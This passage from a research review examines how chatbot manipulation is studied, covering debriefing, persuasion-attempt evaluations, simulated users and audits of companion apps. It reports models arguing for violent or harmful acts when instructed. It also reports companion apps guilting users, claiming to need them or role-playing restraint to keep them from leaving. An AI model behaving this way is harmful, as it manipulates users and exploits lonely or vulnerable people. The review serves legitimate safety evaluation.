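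Even so, the excluded students were still in a worse mood than the included students, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation across two experiments. In the second experiment, 52 of 92 students answered a follow-up survey, typically about 11 hours later. The excluded students still felt more affected by the game and tended to think about it more. The samples were small, so the researchers may have missed some benefit from the debriefing. Participants may also remain upset in studies where a companion chatbot makes them feel rejected or guilty, even after they learn that the chatbot was following instructions.

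The same experiments give some evidence about whether learning of the deception is itself upsetting. Students whom the program had included also learned that their fellow players were fake, and their mood was no worse than that of similar students who did not know yet. In *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, participants learned that a stranger they had been earning money for was invented. The researchers noticed no distress, but they observed this only informally, in a small study.

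These were brief encounters with strangers, and people may react differently when they have come to know a chatbot. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 22 adults talked to a companion chatbot called Day for a month, then learned the goals and strategies it had been following. Some felt empowered, while others became disenchanted and felt that something hidden had been in control. The study is too small to show how common each reaction is, but it suggests that longer and more realistic experiments may make the debriefing itself more painful.

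### Withdrawing data and following people up

Participants who learn that they were deceived can usually withdraw their data. This gives them back some control over how their answers are used, but it may distort the results. The measured effect will be too low if people who fell for the manipulation withdraw out of embarrassment, and too high if those who saw through it withdraw in anger. Researchers can't keep the withdrawn answers to check for this, but they can report how many people withdrew from each group.

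A later follow-up can reveal harm that an immediate questionnaire misses, and it gives researchers a chance to correct people again. Follow-ups are needed because false claims can go on shaping people's reasoning after a retraction. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises decades of research on this "continued influence effect", which even detailed corrections rarely remove completely.

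The best evidence on the longer-term effects of debriefing is fairly encouraging. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) showed participants fabricated news stories about COVID-19, corrected each story immediately and contacted the participants a week later. Participants then rated the stories they had already seen as less truthful than fabricated stories that were new to them (18.9 compared with 22.1 out of 100). Seeing the stories also had no harmful effect on participants' plans, such as whether to get vaccinated.

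But some effects remained after debriefing. Participants were more likely to report a false memory of an event if they had seen the story before. For a story about a vaccine company hiding complications, 7.1% of those who had seen it reported a false memory, compared with 2.1% of those who had not. Many people remembered a story without believing it, which is probably less harmful. Even after a second debriefing, though, 11.5% both remembered and believed an invented story about a contact-tracing app.

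The researchers chose not to leave anyone uncorrected for a week, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debriefing rather than from forgetting. Only 37% of the original participants were in the final sample, and they may have been unusually willing to accept the correction. Losing participants can change a conclusion. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people whom a chatbot had argued out of theories about the assassination of Charlie Kirk also believed other popular conspiracy theories slightly less a month later, by 3.3 points. After the researchers adjusted for who had returned, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

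Follow-ups also have risks. Researchers need to keep contact details, which makes the data less anonymous, and asking about a false claim again may remind participants of it. Researchers could reduce the second risk by ending every follow-up with another correction, as Greene and Murphy did.

### Reversing a belief does not undo the deception

Even if a follow-up showed that every false belief was gone and nobody was upset, the researchers would still have deceived people. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Um, 2024) argues that people have a right not to be deceived, and that researchers who violate it can wrong them without harming them.

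Um thinks debriefing is important but can't undo that wrong, because nobody can consent to something that has already happened. Letting participants withdraw their data also comes too late, since it doesn't restore the choice not to take part. Extra pay doesn't help either, and may insult participants by implying that respect can be bought. An apology is hard to take seriously when the researcher planned the deception and would do it again.

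Um accepts that some deceptive research can be justified, because the right can give way to more important considerations, including, in some cases, a study's scientific value. But researchers have to make that case before they begin, and they can't treat a successful debriefing as proof that the deception was acceptable.

*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* makes a related objection to the American Psychological Association's rules. If researchers conceal that a study involves deception, people can't decide whether to take part in deceptive research. Authorised deception largely answers this objection, because participants agree in advance to be deceived. *The Hidden Puppet Master* used it and revealed the chatbot's hidden incentive at the end. Costello and colleagues' correction may have repaired the false belief very well, but a clearer warning beforehand would have let people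 refuse if they object to being lied to.

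## Can manipulation be studied without exposing anyone to it?

Debriefing comes after the manipulation, so it can't spare participants the experience. Researchers can avoid exposing anyone by testing only whether a model will produce manipulative messages, by using a second model to simulate the user, or by examining messages that commercial chatbots already send.

These methods can show whether a chatbot tries to manipulate people, even on topics such as terrorism that experiments on people have to leave out, but not how many people would give in. Simulated people are an unreliable way to estimate that number, even on everyday topics, and nobody can check their accuracy on the most dangerous ones.

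### Testing whether a model tries

A chatbot can't talk anyone into a harmful act if it refuses to argue for it, so *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model tries to persuade (propensity), not how often it succeeds (efficacy). The paper's Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts any message apparently meant to shape someone's beliefs or intended actions, whether or not it would work. Unlike OpenAI's test on Reddit posts, it doesn't need human raters to judge how persuasive each message is.

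The evaluation covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers harmful. The harmful acts are physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors, and torture. Many models refuse to write such statements, so the researchers generated them with a model whose safeguards they had removed.

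For each statement, the test works as follows:

1. The researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user that the statement is right.
2. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out firmly opposed, with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100.
3. The two models talk for three rounds.
4. GPT-4o, in a separate role, labels each persuasive message as an attempt or not, and a smaller model identifies outright refusals.

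The main results come from the first reply. Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o tried to persuade in 59 of 100 cases involving harmful acts, but refused every time the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts. Its safeguards apparently covered helping someone commit a harmful act, but not persuading someone to commit one.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. The table shows how often each model argued for the harmful acts.

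| Model | Results published | Attempts on harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 59% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2025 | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | About 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | Near 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | February 2026 | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | February 2026 | About 25% |

Each result applies to one version of a model with one group of settings. The rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted to persuade on the topics of physical violence and the sexual assault of minors fell by about 50 percentage points between its May and June 2025 releases, after the researchers reported their findings to Google. The wording of the instructions matters less. Gemini 3 Pro still attempted to persuade in 75% of cases when the researchers no longer described the exercise as research or urged the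 model to argue as if its life depended on it.

The test needs no participants, so other researchers can repeat it cheaply. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a version in a public collection of AI tests, includes a March 2026 rerun on three older models. The rerun cost about $16 and roughly matched the original results. GPT-4.1 attempted persuasion in 10% of the cases involving harmful acts, Claude Sonnet 4 in 3% and o4-mini in none.

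The labels are accurate enough to distinguish an attempt rate of 3% from one of 90%, but not 60% from 70%. In a sample of messages, the evaluator agreed with the majority of three researchers 84% of the time, and 77% of the time for harmful acts. With other models as the evaluator and the simulated user, GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful acts ranged from 56% to 74%.

### Why an attempt is not a success

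In one conversation, GPT-4o-mini argued that attacking pedestrians at random might shake society out of its complacency. Few people would find this convincing, but the evaluator counted it as an attempt to persuade, just as it would have counted a skilful appeal to a lonely teenager.

Kowal and colleagues tried to measure persuasion attempts more finely by telling models how hard to argue and asking the evaluator to infer the level from the text. With GPT-4o, the evaluator was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three and 2% with 100, so they kept the yes-or-no label.

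Even a reliable measure of how hard a model tries to manipulate people might not predict whether it succeeds. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a chatbot could use far more manipulative tactics without changing more minds. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google also said the model was more prone to manipulate than earlier models, but found no clear evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues think it probably was, because the estimated odds of changing a belief had roughly doubled, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this.

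A low attempt rate is more informative than a high one, because a model that never attempts persuasion can't persuade anyone. But a test can't prove that the rate is zero. If a model makes no attempt on 100 statements, its true rate on similar statements could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, someone who made 50 unrelated requests would have a 78% chance of getting at least one reply that attempts persuasion. Near-zero results are therefore better evidence of protection against casual misuse than against a determined manipulator.

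The evaluation also tests whether a model obeys an explicit order, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would manipulate someone on its own initiative or build a user's trust over months before exploiting it. The researchers acknowledge this and regard the test as a baseline.

### Can a model predict how far a person will move?

If a model could predict a conversation's effect from its text, researchers could estimate the harm without surveying the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested this with PUPPET, a dataset of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain.

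Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to the chatbot for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. In four, the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as making the user dependent on it) or beneficial (such as encouraging healthy ways of coping). In the other two, it was neutral. Half of the conditions of each type had the chatbot tailor its arguments to the participant's personality, values and circumstances. At every turn, the manipulative chatbots received three randomly chosen tactics, such as guilt, false scarcity or an appeal to authority, and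 could use one or none.

A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that participants moved towards the harmful belief. Across all six conditions, ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. A smaller replication with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash found almost the same average change, 15.8 points.

The researchers then scored every conversation with four existing methods for detecting manipulation, deceit or persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, eight had almost no correlation with how far beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, and its correlation was only 0.14. (A correlation of 0 means no consistent relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

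This is good evidence against using existing tactic detectors as a substitute for measuring beliefs, but it doesn't prove that tactics are harmless. The researchers counted movement in either direction, so a participant who moved away from the chatbot's position counted the same as one who moved toward it. Tactics are also hard to label, and labelling errors can hide a real relationship between tactics and belief change. Two trained people who read the same replies agreed on the tactic only 55% of the time.

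Four language models did better when the researchers asked them directly to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the participant's initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the participant's profile made no consistent difference.

### What a correlation of 0.46 is worth

Changes in belief varied between participants with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Someone who never read the conversations and predicted the average change for everybody would therefore be off by about 22 points, using a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. With a correlation of *r*, the best achievable error is

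22 × √(1 − *r*²).

For *r* = 0.46 this is 19.5 points. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, had an actual error of 20.0 points, and the other three were off by about 21 or 22. Reading the conversation therefore only slightly improved the prediction for an individual.

The models were somewhat more useful for ranking conversations. If changes in belief followed a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.46 would pick the more influential of two random conversations about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A company could use such a model to decide which conversations its staff should read first, but not to conclude that a particular user was unharmed.

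Large samples only partly solve the problem, because random errors largely cancel out over 1,000 conversations but a consistent bias remains. Without the profiles, GPT-4o underestimated changes by 1.3 points on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash overestimated them by 2.1 and Llama 3.1 by 2.8. DeepSeek V3.1 had no clear bias.

Llama overestimated changes more when the hidden incentive was harmful than when it was beneficial, so a tester who relied on it would exaggerate the difference between a harmful chatbot and a helpful one. As with hypothetical stakes, a bias that was the same for every chatbot would cancel out in this comparison.

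These predictions also depended on real people, because the models could read what each participant had written, including any sign of agreement or annoyance. A tester who avoids exposing anyone has no such replies, so a model has to invent them.

### How well do simulated people behave like real ones?

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) created a simulated counterpart for each of 391 British participants. The participants gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their opinions again. Six language models then did the same task, using each participant's demographic details and personality scores.

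When the models' input also included a participant's starting opinion, five of the six predicted the average final opinion with no clear bias. But their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Without the real starting opinions, all six failed, because they couldn't predict those opinions from a person's age, background and personality.

The models also changed their stated opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. That is a serious flaw for research on manipulation, where the worst harm may come from a few people who change a lot. If 2 in 100 people would hand over their savings and the other 98 would ignore the chatbot, a simulation in which all 100 became slightly more trusting might match the average effect but miss the two who would lose their savings. The models also failed to predict which comments people would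 find convincing, so they would be a poor guide to which arguments a manipulator might use.

Researchers can build better simulations of how people respond to persuasion. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after each message from a persuasive chatbot. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest changed it a lot early on and then partly returned to their original view. Ordinary simulated listeners did not reproduce these patterns.

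The researchers then built a simulated listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, which a program updates after each argument. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the belief that social media makes people stupid. A language model rated how human the conversations seemed, scoring this listener 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for an ordinary simulated listener.

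That score is encouraging, but it came from a language model, which may share the simulated listener's assumptions about how people behave. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing models' judgements with changes of mind that the people themselves confirmed.

The choice of simulated listener can also change the conclusion. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the ordinary listener moved towards the position of a deliberately naive persuader, while the one with the belief network moved slightly away from it. The ranking of leading models as persuaders also depended on which listener was used. A company that tested its chatbot on only one of them could misjudge whether a new version was more persuasive than the last.

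### Can researchers trust a simulation on topics they can't check?

Researchers need simulated people most for topics like self-harm and terrorist recruitment, where they can't use real ones. But they can check a simulation only on topics where they have human data, and those topics are milder. PUPPET left out self-harm and other extreme topics, and participants in Pohl and colleagues' study discussed football.

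Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that a chatbot will persuade 10% of people to buy a supplement, and also predicts that it will persuade no one to join a terrorist group. The second prediction could still be wrong. AI developers train their models to reject terrorism, so a model playing a potential recruit may resist because of that training when a real person would not. The people most at risk of recruitment are also rare, so few of them would have been in the sample used to check the simulation.

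Prediction accuracy varies even among mild conversations. In PUPPET, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with actual changes at 0.54 when the chatbot had a harmful incentive and tailored its arguments. When it tailored its arguments but had a beneficial incentive, the four models' correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.34. Pohl and colleagues found that errors on different topics partly cancelled out, so the overall results looked better than those for single topics.

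Researchers could test a simulation the same way as forecasts based on milder topics, by comparing its predictions with human results on increasingly serious topics, up to the limit an ethics board allows. If the predictions were accurate, researchers would have some reason to trust the simulation slightly beyond that limit, but not on a topic as far beyond it as terrorism.

The main result of the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation doesn't depend on whether its simulated user changes its mind realistically, because the simulated user only has to keep the conversation going. The choice of model for that role does have some effect, since replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the measured attempt rate on harmful acts from 64% to 71%.

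### What companion apps say when users leave

Researchers can study manipulative chatbots that companies already sell instead of building their own. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how apps that offer artificial friends or partners respond when a user says goodbye.

In three collections of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer ones. An app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

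For the audit, the researchers collected 200 real replies from each of six popular apps to goodbyes from simulated users. GPT-4o wrote four messages to start each conversation, and the researchers then sent a prepared goodbye, so no customer had to receive a manipulative message for the study.

Two of the researchers classified the replies and judged 374 of the 1,000 from five of the apps (37.4%) to be manipulative. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, sent no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

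Unlike most experiments, the audit can show that these commercial chatbots manipulate users without researchers instructing them to, after only four exchanges. It doesn't show whether the companies intended this, since a chatbot might have learned this behavior in training, or how often real customers receive such messages. Each simulated user was new to the app or character, and an app might respond quite differently to someone who has used it for a year.

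### Why observation can't easily show cause

An audit with simulated users can't show whether the messages work, because no real person is deciding whether to stay or leave. Records of real customers would show how long people stayed after each message, but not whether the message made them stay. An app might send its most emotional replies to people who are already deeply attached to it and would have stayed anyway. Comparing PolyBuzz with Flourish wouldn't help much either, because people who want a romantic character and people who want wellbeing advice probably differ in many other ways.

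To test how manipulative messages affect people, De Freitas and colleagues had to expose people to them. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
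| Claimed to need the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Said the user was leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Pressed the user for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Role-played physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Hinted at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Participants seem to have stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of those who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

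The design probably influenced the size of these effects. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so most had no pressing reason to leave. Participants who wanted to hear what the hint was about also had to send at least one more message, which partly explains why the hint produced the most messages.

Even this brief exposure may have upset some people. After one participant posted about the experiment on Reddit, another wrote that the chatbot was like a former partner who had threatened suicide.

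The final study avoided live manipulation by asking people to imagine it. The researchers recruited 1,186 people and analysed answers from 1,137. Each person read a goodbye and one reply from an invented app, then rated how manipulative the reply was and how likely they would be to stop using the app. All five manipulative replies scored higher for manipulativeness than the neutral one. On a 100-point scale, the intention to stop using the app averaged 74 when the app role-played restraining the user and 70 when it claimed to need the user, compared with 46 after the neutral reply.

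The hint that kept people longest in the live experiment scored only 43, no different from the neutral reply. Someone who relied only on the imagined scenario might have dismissed it as harmless. People can say whether a message seems manipulative, but their answer doesn't reliably predict how well it would work on them.

### Which questions still need people?

| Question | Can researchers answer it without manipulating anyone? |
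|---|---|
| Will a model argue for a harmful act when told to? | Yes, by testing for attempts |
| Do commercial chatbots send manipulative messages unprompted? | Yes, by auditing them with simulated users |
| Do people consider a message manipulative? | Yes, with an imagined scenario |
| Which chatbots or messages should researchers test first? | Partly, with predictions or simulated people |
| How many people would a message influence? | No, this needs an experiment |
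| Who is most affected, and for how long? | No, this needs an experiment with follow-up |
| How many people could a chatbot recruit to terrorism? | No, and an experiment would be unethical |

Developers can still reduce a risk that nobody can measure. Suppose a terrorist group wants a model to recruit people in a million conversations. If the model tries in 90% of them and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the group gains 90 recruits. If the developer cuts the attempt rate to 1%, the group gains one. The success rate is invented, but the number of recruits would fall by the same proportion at any success rate, provided that the remaining attempts were no more persuasive than before and the group didn't switch to another model.
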